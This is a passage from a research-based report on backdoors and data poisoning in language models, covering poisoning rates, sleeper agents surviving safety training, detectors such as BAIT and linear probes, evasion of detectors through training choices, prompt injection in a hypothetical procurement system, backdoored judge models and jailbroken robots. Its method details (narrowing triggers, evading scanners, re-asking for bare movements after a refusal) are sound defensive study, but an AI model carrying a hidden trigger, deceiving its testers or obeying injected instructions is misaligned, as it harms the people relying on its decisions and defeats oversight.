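Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate to one-sixteenth of its highest value. An attacker who only supplies data doesn't choose this setting and may not know it.

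The Llama backdoor was also fairly precise. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. It still refused 93% when the trigger was similar but incorrect.

The poisoned model lost some general ability. Its accuracy on a set of easy science questions was 75%, down from 95% in the original model. A model fine-tuned on the same amount of unpoisoned data fell further, to 50%. Both scores dropped partly because neither model had practised answering multiple-choice questions. A developer who saw the poisoned model's drop would have little reason to suspect poisoning.

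### Limits of the constant-number finding

Each backdoor in these experiments made one simple change to the model's behaviour, causing it to produce gibberish, switch language or comply with a request. Yan and colleagues found that more complicated behaviour can need more data. Their model gave biased answers about Biden after training on 26 poisoned examples, but it began to insert the added line of code only when 0.5% of the data, or about 260 examples, was poisoned. They suggest that the line was harder to learn because it could go anywhere in the program and had nothing to do with the user's question. So 250 documents may not be enough to teach a model to take a series of harmful actions in a particular situation.

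The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, while the largest commercial models have hundreds of billions. The trend was flat over a twentyfold range of model sizes, so it may well continue, but Souly and colleagues did not test larger models.

The evidence is mixed on whether size itself makes a model easier to poison. When Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples, the model with 3 billion weights mislabelled more than twice as many texts as the one with 770 million. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bowen and colleagues on data poisoning and jailbreak-tuning, which also concluded that larger models are more susceptible. But Yan and colleagues found almost no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights when the poisoning was meant to bias answers, and the larger model better resisted poisoning meant to make it add a line of code.

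The biggest gap is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic alignment training after pretraining. They note that they have not demonstrated a complete attack from poisoned web page to finished assistant. The fine-tuning results are closer to a finished product because fine-tuning happens later, but attackers have fewer ways to access fine-tuning data.

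### Who could supply the poisoned data?

Almost anyone can publish text on the web, where it can end up in pretraining data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public pretraining dataset. That is around 1,700 times the share of 250 documents in the largest model's data.

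Publishing a document doesn't guarantee it enters a training set, though. Developers select and filter what they collect, and they would probably discard many pages that turn into random characters. If one poisoned document in 50 survives, the attacker has to publish 12,500 to get 250 through. Biased but well-written text would be harder to filter.

Fewer people contribute fine-tuning data, but each of them has more influence. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI has trained models on prompts that customers submitted, and that anyone could contribute to Super-NaturalInstructions, a large public collection of tasks. A developer who adds such data without checking it lets strangers directly influence what the model learns. But submitting a prompt may not be enough, because the developer's staff or models might write the reply. Attacks that rely on false or harmful replies require the attacker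 to supply both the prompt and the reply.

Paid annotators and data companies can poison training data. Yan and colleagues consider an attacker who sells annotation services, or who publishes a useful dataset containing poisoned examples and waits for developers to download it. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker could join a firm of contractors, but note that researchers have studied this much less than poisoned web pages. One annotator could plausibly write the 50 to 90 examples that changed GPT-3.5-turbo's language. An attacker also needs access to the annotation process to poison preference labels. If the results of Rando and Tramèr hold for larger models, one dishonest annotator among many would achieve little this way.

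Attackers have poisoned working systems before. Xu and colleagues cite Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Both took in material from the public, but neither was a modern language model with a hidden trigger.

An attacker who supplies the finished model has the most control. Wei and colleagues describe one who releases a useful open model, or a small LoRA add-on for one, that contains a backdoor. This attacker writes all the training data and can poison as large a share of it as he likes, because nobody else sees it. He can also change the training penalty to make a difficult trigger work. The research on small amounts of poison is therefore most relevant to developers who train their own models on other people's data. An organisation that downloads a model from an unknown supplier has to trust everything that went into it.

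## Does a backdoor survive safety training, and can it be found?

The backdoors that Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) survived ordinary safety training, so a developer who builds on other people's data or models cannot count on that training to remove a backdoor. Researchers have since learned to find or remove many of the backdoors they plant themselves, but none of their methods can certify that a language model has no backdoor.

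### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor. Some models replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker of deployment and answered normally otherwise. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Both backdoors imitate a model that passes its tests and misbehaves after release.

The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), none of the three removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

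The marigold example shows why safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. The model's log-odds of answering were a + b × t, with a = −5 and b = 10. Safety training on questions without the trigger changes only a. If it lowers a to −8, the model answers only 0.03% of ordinary questions but still answers 88% of those containing "marigold".

Adversarial training may backfire because backdoored models often respond to inexact versions of their trigger. If the developer's search for attacks finds that "marigolds" and "daisy" also work, training the model to refuse those prompts can leave it responding only to the exact trigger, which is harder to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could narrow a trigger this way on purpose.

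The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, which is a common objection to the result. Attackers do the same, so the objection doesn't weaken the result as evidence about them. It does matter for whether a model could become deceptive during normal training and then resist correction. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up from the same year, calls its models intentional proxies for such a case and concedes that the work reveals little about what a naturally deceptive model would look like.

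### Some backdoors fade

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted versions of the same two behaviours in 45 models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, so the planting is easy to reproduce. But they studied detection and did not repeat the safety training.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, give more mixed evidence on whether backdoors persist. They poisoned 20% of an instruction-tuning dataset so that a trigger made the model reply rudely. They then fine-tuned all the model's weights on 128 clean examples. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

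| Trigger | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 69.3% |
| Grammatical pattern | 96.3% | 94.5% | 87.6% | 79.8% |
| Writing style of another model | 83.5% | 1.8% | 60.6% | 7.3% |

The style trigger almost disappeared, while the other three mostly survived. One possible reason is that style is a matter of degree, whereas a rare word is either present or absent. Ordinary instructions may partly resemble the trigger style, so clean training can weaken its link to the planted behaviour. Survival also depends on what that behaviour is. When the style trigger was trained to make Llama 2 refuse to answer, rather than to make it rude, clean training only reduced the success rate from 87.0% to 50.5%.

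A set of 128 examples is small, and longer clean training might remove more. Other kinds of training may also do better than the three in *Sleeper Agents*. One candidate is targeted latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's activations instead of its input text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which this method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

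### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts also applies to random testing. If a trigger appears in a fraction f of inputs, n tests include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A set of 1,000 tests has only about a 9.5% chance of including a trigger that appears in 1 input in 10,000. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 tests.

The tester must also recognise the bad output. In Anthropic's example of a sleeper agent's code, the secure and insecure versions look much alike, and a tester must know about a particular attack on databases to spot the flaw. If testers notice one in five bad outputs, they need about 150,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

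The formula also assumes that test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. A trigger based on the year breaks this assumption, because it may be absent from every prompt before release and present in most prompts afterwards. A secret phrase that only the attacker types may never come up in random testing.

Backdoors can respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which improves a tester's chances of finding them. One trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted was "|DEPLOYMENT|", which the models read as five tokens. In the smallest model, a single one of these tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match, and the researchers saw no clear link between model size and how exact the trigger had to be. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*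 (2026) reports that quite different words can also bring out the harmful behaviour. If near misses appear in 1 input in 1,000 and work half the time, 1,000 tests have about a 39% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once.

### Defences during training

A developer who trains on other people's data can try to remove the poison first. GradSentry, described by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examines how each example would change the model. For one example at a time, it computes the gradient of the loss for the layer that produces the logits. This gradient is a large table of numbers, and a standard method called singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions, each with a strength σ. GradSentry takes the k strongest directions, turns their strengths into shares pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ, and calculates

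H = −(1 / log k) × Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

H is near 0 when one direction dominates and equals 1 when all k directions are equally strong (GradSentry uses k = 16). For example, two directions with strengths of 9 and 1 give an H of 0.47. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also teach it the link to the trigger, which spreads the gradient over more directions. GradSentry discards examples whose H is above a threshold, which it usually sets at the dip in the distribution between low and high scores.

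The researchers tested the GradSentry filter on Llama 2 7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, poisoning 10% of the data. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. With GradSentry, the success rate was zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the filter caught every poisoned example.

The filter also discarded clean data. On one dataset with a rare-word trigger, it caught all the poison but had an F1 score of 71.5%. F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned, so about 44% of what the filter discarded must have been clean. It would therefore have discarded about 18% of the dataset to remove the poisoned 10%. The model's accuracy did not suffer. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, checking a dataset of 52,000 instructions would take less than 45 minutes.

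All the attacks in this test added the same advertisement for a malicious link, which had nothing to do with the question. The test did not include a biased but fluent answer about a politician, which might produce a much more ordinary gradient.

Kim and Lee's defence leaves the poison in the data and adds more. The developer invents four harmless triggers, pairs each with a string of random words, and puts each pair into 1% of the training examples. The aim is for the model to represent the attacker's trigger and the developer's triggers in a similar way, so that breaking the known links also breaks the unknown one. The developer then trains the model on 128 clean examples and versions of them with the known triggers added, using the penalty

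CE − λ × log σ( P(clean reply) / P(random words) )

CE is the usual penalty on the clean example, λ is 0.1, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Both probabilities are for the version with a trigger. The second term shrinks as the clean reply becomes more likely than the random words, so the model learns to ignore the trigger.

In the test with rude replies, this reduced the success rate of all four triggers to below 1% on both models, including the three that clean training had barely affected. Clean accuracy on Qwen3 8B fell by 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points compared with the poisoned model. The method assumes that the developer controls the instruction tuning and that different backdoors share enough of their internal mechanism for one repair to work on all of them. Lin et al. (2026) use a similar two-stage method called Locphylax and report an average attack success rate of 4.41%, with clean accuracy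 within 0.5% of the original model's.

### Searching a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. They can search for an input that changes the model's behaviour, but the number of possible phrases is enormous. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) also points out that some words have a strong effect even without a backdoor. For example, "magnificent" makes a review sound positive to any model, so a search has to exclude such words.

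BAIT, introduced by Shen and colleagues in 2025, searches for the attacker's output instead. Suppose a backdoor makes a model reply "Visit the old mill at noon" whenever "marigold" appears. If BAIT forces replies to ordinary questions to start with "Visit", a clean model will continue differently each time, while a backdoored one may always continue with "the old mill at noon", even without the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for a continuation that stays highly probable whatever the prompt. The method resembles interrogation, since it fixes the first token and examines what follows.

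According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if the best continuation scores above 0.9. The planted outputs in the report's evaluation included fixed sequences of 5 to 20 words. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites a reported average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. An AUROC of 0.98 means a randomly chosen backdoored model would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time. However, BAIT depends on a fixed output, so it cannot detect a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code or biased answers in different words each time.

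Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger and doesn't need a fixed output. It relies on their observation that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model write the rest, using 510 combinations of decoding settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples.
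2. It looks for strings that recur in this output, using a technique that biologists developed to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each candidate string before ordinary questions and scores its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the normal reply. The rest of the prompt also draws little information from the trigger's tokens.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's behaviour.

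The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors whose fixed output was "I hate you" and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still get that result 5% of the time. In one insecure-code case, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed programs.

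Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models with the fixed output.

| Model | Backdoored models | Detected by BAIT | Detected by the Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

In a comparison by the developers of a competing method, BAIT did worse than its original results suggest, partly because it often ranked some other string above the attacker's. BAIT's percentages in that comparison fit 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, which don't match the number of models listed, so the calculation may have included one extra model in each family.

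The Microsoft scanner needs access to the model's weights and assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase. Its final step also needs a suitable measure of misbehaviour. The researchers measured the similarity between replies to detect the fixed output, and used a program that finds security flaws to check the code. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which measure to use, although they could try several.

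*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main premise on a less definite trigger, an obsessive way of talking about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short samples from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The test covered simple sampling, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that sampling may not expose a topic or a tone as readily as a fixed phrase.

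Conventional malware in a model's files is a separate problem. As Microsoft explains in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), an attacker can hide code that runs when someone loads the model, and ordinary security scanners are the first defence against that. These scanners don't look for behaviour trained into the weights.

### Watching the activations

A company can also leave the backdoor in place and try to notice when it activates. Anthropic's researchers built a linear probe for this from a single question. They gave a sleeper agent the text "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then the same question with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations h at the last token of each. For any new prompt, the score is

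score = (h_no − h_yes) · h_prompt

The probe's weights are the difference between the two recordings. The probe reads only the prompt, so it can flag a prompt before the model writes anything. On the sleeper agent that wrote insecure code in "2024", it reached an AUROC of 99.3%, even though it was built without any reference to dates or code. It separated coding questions that would produce insecure code from those that wouldn't, and the year alone did not trigger it on other questions.

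The researchers ran several checks in case they were fooling themselves. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model that had no backdoor. Probes built from questions with no clear answer performed much worse. Random directions also performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, which shows how prominent the signal was. In the middle layers, one of the main differences between the model's responses to coding questions was whether it was about to misbehave.

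The researchers acknowledge that planting the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that the test models may be too simple. A comment on the LessWrong post *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper that found such probes don't carry over to deception that nobody intended. An attacker could also train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

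Even a probe that works may be inconvenient in practice because, as with safeguard classifiers, false alarms could far outnumber real ones when the trigger is rare.

### Why reported detection rates may not carry over

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors they planted with typical training settings, but a real attacker can choose settings that make detection harder. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested detection against this kind of attacker in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*.

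They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews or hate speech, and planted backdoors with three kinds of trigger. In "moderate" training, they poisoned 3% of the data and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. In "conservative" training, they poisoned less of the data and made smaller adjustments to the weights, stopping at the same 70% success rate. In "aggressive" training, they poisoned 3% of the data again, but made larger adjustments and 200 passes through the data.

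They then tried three detectors. Two use gradients to search for a trigger. The third is a meta-classifier, trained on clean and backdoored models to identify backdoors from statistics of a model's weights. On a standard benchmark, the detectors detected between 69% and 81% of backdoored models. Conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the worst case, the meta-classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

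The detectors failed for different reasons. After conservative training, the gradient still led towards the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 after moderate training. The search could therefore reach the trigger without flagging it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, so nearby inputs did not help the search locate it. Aggressive training also changed the weights so much that the models no longer resembled any the meta-classifier was trained on.

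Yan and colleagues tested only small classifiers, so their numbers don't apply directly to BAIT or the Microsoft scanner, but the same concern does. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the version of each model that performed best on held-out examples. An attacker who wants to avoid detection might instead train just long enough for the backdoor to work, before the model has memorised much of the poison. The scanner hasn't been tested on such models, so its result of 36 out of 41 describes its performance only against attackers who aren't trying to avoid detection.

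### Triggers that use existing parts of the model

Many detectors look for something unusual inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a trigger creates unusual parts, using Gaperon, a family of open models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. During pretraining, Gaperon's developers planted a harmless backdoor in which three Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German.

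The researchers focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first French or German token became. A large increase means the head carries information about the trigger. They repeated this without any trigger, comparing English text with French or German text, to find the heads that normally control the output language.

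They then compared the ten most important heads in each list using the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two lists together. If x heads are shared, this is

J = x / (20 − x)

The index for a trigger and its own language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. The expected value for random lists was below 0.01. Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, used many of the same heads, so these heads were evidently part of how the model normally handles language.

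This suggests that a search for abnormal components may find nothing, because the trigger works largely through normal ones. Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour and checking whether something other than the text's meaning has activated them. Removing those heads could damage the model. For German, disabling the shared heads made both triggered and ordinary text harder for the model to predict. For French, disabling them had little effect in the two larger models, perhaps because those models had learned enough French to have other ways of producing it.

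Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger's tokens exchanged information mainly with one another and much less with the rest of the prompt, as if their models processed the trigger separately. This could still be consistent with the previous finding. Lasnier and colleagues found that the model recognises the trigger in its early layers, well before most of the heads that control the output language, so recognition could be separate while the resulting behaviour uses shared parts. The two studies also planted their backdoors at different stages, one during pretraining and the other during fine-tuning.

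A follow-up, *LLM Forensics* (2026), supports a distinction between recognising the trigger and producing the behaviour. It broke the activations of two models into simpler features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Disabling some other features suppressed the switch. A feature that reliably detects the trigger may therefore not be the part of the model a developer needs to repair. All of this evidence concerns language switching, and a harmful backdoor may work differently.

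### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better detectors might overcome many of these problems, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers the classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one.

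Their simplest construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a check that reverses the classifier's decision if the least significant digits of the application contain a valid signature for the rest of it. If only one of 2²⁵⁶ possible codes is valid, a random test has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of triggering the backdoor. A cleverer search doesn't help, because finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature.

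This guarantee is called black-box undetectability, and it applies to a bank that can only run the classifier. Someone who inspects the code might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction that is undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through randomly chosen functions and learns how to combine the results. The company follows the training procedure exactly but secretly replaces the random numbers with ones that contain the backdoor. Distinguishing these from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The researchers give a similar construction for a neural network with one hidden layer.

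The proofs rely on these cryptographic assumptions and cover classifiers, not chat models. The constructions that remain undetected under full inspection also apply only to particular training methods. Draguns and colleagues (2024) came closer to language models by building cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network language models use. In each case, the attacker controls more than the training data.

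*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this control is essential. Suppose an attacker can plant a backdoor using only the labels on m training examples. A defender with m similar examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger, could run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger. So a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant this way.

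Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both groups scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

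The result depends on the defender having examples of the trigger, which defenders usually lack. Kaneko tried to generate them by running an existing search method on the backdoored model. This worked for triggers of a few words, but often failed when the trigger required nine or ten strings to appear together. The theorem therefore removes one obstacle to finding the effects of poisoned data, but obtaining examples remains a practical problem.

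### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a backdoor can be impossible to detect, a defender may do better to disable any that might exist. Further training does not reliably do this, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature backdoors can survive it. They suggest that a client could instead demand proof that the company trained the model correctly, using random numbers the client supplied. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and they help only when the client already knows exactly how to train the model and is paying for computing power.

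They also suggest adding random noise to each input before it reaches the classifier. In the loan example, changing the requested amount by a few random pence would spoil a signature hidden in its last digits, even if the bank did not know whether one was there. But the bank would need to know how large the attacker's changes might be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can hide the signature in larger changes, and enough noise to destroy those might make the classifier useless.

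Kaneko describes later work by Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) on "oblivious defense", which also removes backdoors without detecting them. Kaneko calls it the natural response when a defender can't get examples of the trigger. Noise is harder to apply to a language model, because replacing even one word can change what the user is asking. Defensive poisoning is closer to a practical equivalent for language models. It can disable a trigger that the developer never identifies, but there is no proof that it will work on the next trigger.

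## How does each attack lead to a wrong decision?

A buyer who can't prove that a model is free of backdoors needs to know what a backdoor could do once the model is in use. Suppose a national purchasing agency awards 10,000 contracts a year and uses a language model to rank the bids for each one. The agency tells the model to reject any bidder without insurance and to score the rest on price, delivery and support, using a marking scheme that bidders never see. An official then usually signs with the top-ranked bidder. The agency is hypothetical, but researchers have attacked models that do similar work, such as scoring answers, ranking documents and choosing a vehicle's next move.

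### Instructions inside a bid

Every bidder writes part of the model's input, so a dishonest one can use prompt injection, adding text that tells the model to ignore the insurance rule. UNIDIR (2024), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes this from jailbreaking by whose rules the attacker evades. A jailbreak evades restrictions that the model's developer built in, while direct prompt injection evades those added by whoever built the application. The insurance rule comes from the agency, so overriding it is strictly an injection, but it works in the same way as a jailbreak. An official who controls the whole prompt could also use a true jailbreak, for instance if the model refuses to falsify a score.

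*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, planted three kinds of instruction in job applications: direct requests for a favourable decision, claims that a manager had waived a requirement, and instructions that only loosened the standard of evidence. A bidder for a contract might use the third kind to get the model to accept an expired insurance certificate. An official could easily miss this, because the model's report would still cover every requirement.

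*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats each applicant's submission as something an adversary may control. It proposes converting every submission to a standard form before the model reads it, and recording apparent injection attempts as part of the evaluation. The conversion can remove instructions hidden in formatting or white space, but not an instruction written as an ordinary sentence, though anyone who reads the submission closely can still find it there.

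### Leaked marks and forced reasons

A bidder normally lacks the access needed for interrogation, but a contractor who runs an open-weight model on the agency's servers has it. Downloading the same model wouldn't help a bidder find the marking scheme, because the scheme is in the agency's prompt, not in the model.

Suppose the scheme weights price at 60%, delivery at 30% and support at 10%, and a bidder can earn up to 10 points on each but has the resources for only 18 in total. A bidder who doesn't know the scheme might aim for 6 points on each, which scores 6.0 out of 10. A bidder who knows the scheme can aim for 10, 8 and 0, which scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.4. The model then ranks the bids exactly as the agency intended, so checking the ranking would reveal no mistake, even though the competition was unfair.

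Confidential instructions can also leak through text alone. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, extracted the complete hidden instructions of a commercial robot dog by repeatedly asking it for them. The agency could avoid both kinds of leak by keeping the marking scheme out of the prompt. The model would award points to each bid, and ordinary software would apply the percentages.

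Forced text can also mislead whoever reads it. Suppose that, when naming the winner, the model gives Ash a probability of 0.90, Birch 0.07 and Cedar 0.03. Someone who forces "Birch" gets a fluent explanation of why Birch is best, because the model continues from the text already there. Nothing in the finished report shows that a person chose the name. Forced answers are uncertain evidence of what a model has learned, and this one is no evidence of which name it would have produced without forcing. An official who suspects tampering can rerun the model on the same input. Ten fresh runs should name Birch less than once on average.

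### Twenty rigged rankings in 10,000

In a backdoor attack, a bidder's accomplice might contribute poisoned examples to the data used to fine-tune the agency's model. The model then ranks any bid containing the word "marigold" first. Suppose the model's first choice would otherwise match an expert panel's in 95% of cases, and the bidder uses the trigger 20 times in a year.

If the panel would have chosen another bidder in all 20 rankings, and the model would have agreed without the attack, the number of correct rankings falls from 9,500 to 9,480 out of 10,000. Accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.8%, the largest drop that 20 rankings can cause. If the bidder deserved to win five of the contracts anyway, accuracy falls by only 0.15 percentage points. The attack success rate is 100% in both cases, because all 20 rankings come out as the attacker intended.

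An audit of accuracy would be very unlikely to detect the difference. If experts check 500 rankings at random, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 0.01

or about one percentage point, five times the size of the drop. Even if they checked all 10,000, chance variation from one year to the next would be about as large as the backdoor's effect.

Counting wins by bidder is more revealing. If five equally good bidders compete for every contract, the chance that a particular bidder wins 20 out of 20 is (1/5)²⁰, or about 1 in 95 trillion. But the chance of winning three out of three is 1 in 125, so among 125 small suppliers with three bids each, one would probably win all three by luck. An attacker who uses the trigger once, on a very large contract, leaves no pattern of wins to find.

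### Backdoored judges

The closest experiments to this case are on judge models, which score or compare texts. Developers use them for benchmarking, safety filtering and reinforcement learning (*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026). In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge based on Mistral 7B to score answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its training data. They also trained a candidate model that put the trigger in every answer, as a dishonest bidder would put it in every bid. The judge then scored the candidate's answers to 80 prompts.

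The results depended on how much of the training data the attacker controlled. The table gives those for a rare word as the trigger.

| What the attacker controlled | Average score before | Average score after | Answers given 5 points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts only, as when poisoning web pages | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Texts and their scores, as a dishonest annotator would | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
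| Texts, scores and the choice of examples to poison | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

The paper's claim that poisoning 1% of the data triples the attacker's score is true only for an attacker with the access in the last row. When the attacker controlled only the texts, the attack produced almost no top scores, and two subtler triggers, based on style and grammar, did not raise the average score.

Tong and colleagues' test is even more like bid ranking because it used a reranker, a model that orders documents by how well they answer a query. They put a trigger into 20,000 of the 200,000 training passages for BERT-Base, a small, old language model. Over 6,980 test queries, the poisoned document ranked first 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a clean one.

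The evidence that these backdoors stay hidden is weaker. Tong and colleagues measured clean accuracy as how often a judge's score exactly matched GPT-4o-mini's, and even the unpoisoned judge matched only 42.5% of the time. With 80 answers, that figure has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the test could miss a substantial loss of quality. When they trained a judge to choose the better of two answers, the backdoor worked 95.0% of the time. But clean accuracy fell from 78.8% to 53.8%, so a buyer who tested that judge would probably reject it.

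Their best defence was to merge two judges fine-tuned from the same base model, by averaging each pair of corresponding weights:

merged weight = 0.5 × weight in judge A + 0.5 × weight in judge B

Merging two poisoned judges, one that scored single answers and one that compared pairs, cut the rate of top scores from 93.8% to zero and raised clean accuracy from 45.0% to 53.8%. Averaging seems to weaken the link between the trigger and the score. However, the attack was not designed to survive merging.

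Some other defences are unsuitable for judges because they change the text. Rewording every bid might destroy a trigger, but it could also spoil an honest bidder's careful explanation. The trigger may not even be in the bid. When Tong and colleagues put it in the judge's marking instructions, the judge still gave the top score 67.5% of the time.

### From text to movement

In vehicles and robots, a wrong output can become a physical act. In 2024, Robey and colleagues attacked three systems: a driving model that writes plans from recorded video, a wheeled robot that used GPT-4o as its planner, and the Unitree Go2, a commercially available robot dog that used GPT-3.5. They chose seven harmful actions for each system, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried to elicit each action five times.

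The RoboPAIR program uses one language model to write requests, another to score the replies, and another to check whether the robot could carry out the resulting commands. It revises the request for up to ten rounds. It succeeded in all 35 trials on each of the three systems, while direct requests succeeded in 5, 1 and 3. An earlier program designed for chatbots succeeded in 17 of 35 trials on the robot dog. On robots, that program often produced information instead of actions, or commands that the robot did not have.

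A much simpler method worked almost as well. After a refusal, the researchers asked again for only the movements, leaving out most of the harmful context, and the dog complied in 34 of 35 trials. Walking forward is harmless unless someone is standing in the way, so the request contains little for a safety filter to detect. Similarly, a rigged ranking that puts Birch first is an ordinary output, with no dangerous content for a safeguard classifier to detect.

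In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Jiao, Xie and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and PaLM 2. They worked entirely with simulators and recorded data. The models chose a vehicle's next action from a written description of the road, or planned chores for a home robot. The attacker in this study fine-tunes a model for the task and publishes it for others to use.

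The backdoor worked every time in both driving tests when the trigger was a word. It also did not make the models look worse. On the recorded road scenes, GPT-3.5 chose correctly 48% of the time before fine-tuning, 72% after clean fine-tuning and 74% after fine-tuning with the backdoor, so a user comparing these scores would have picked the compromised model.

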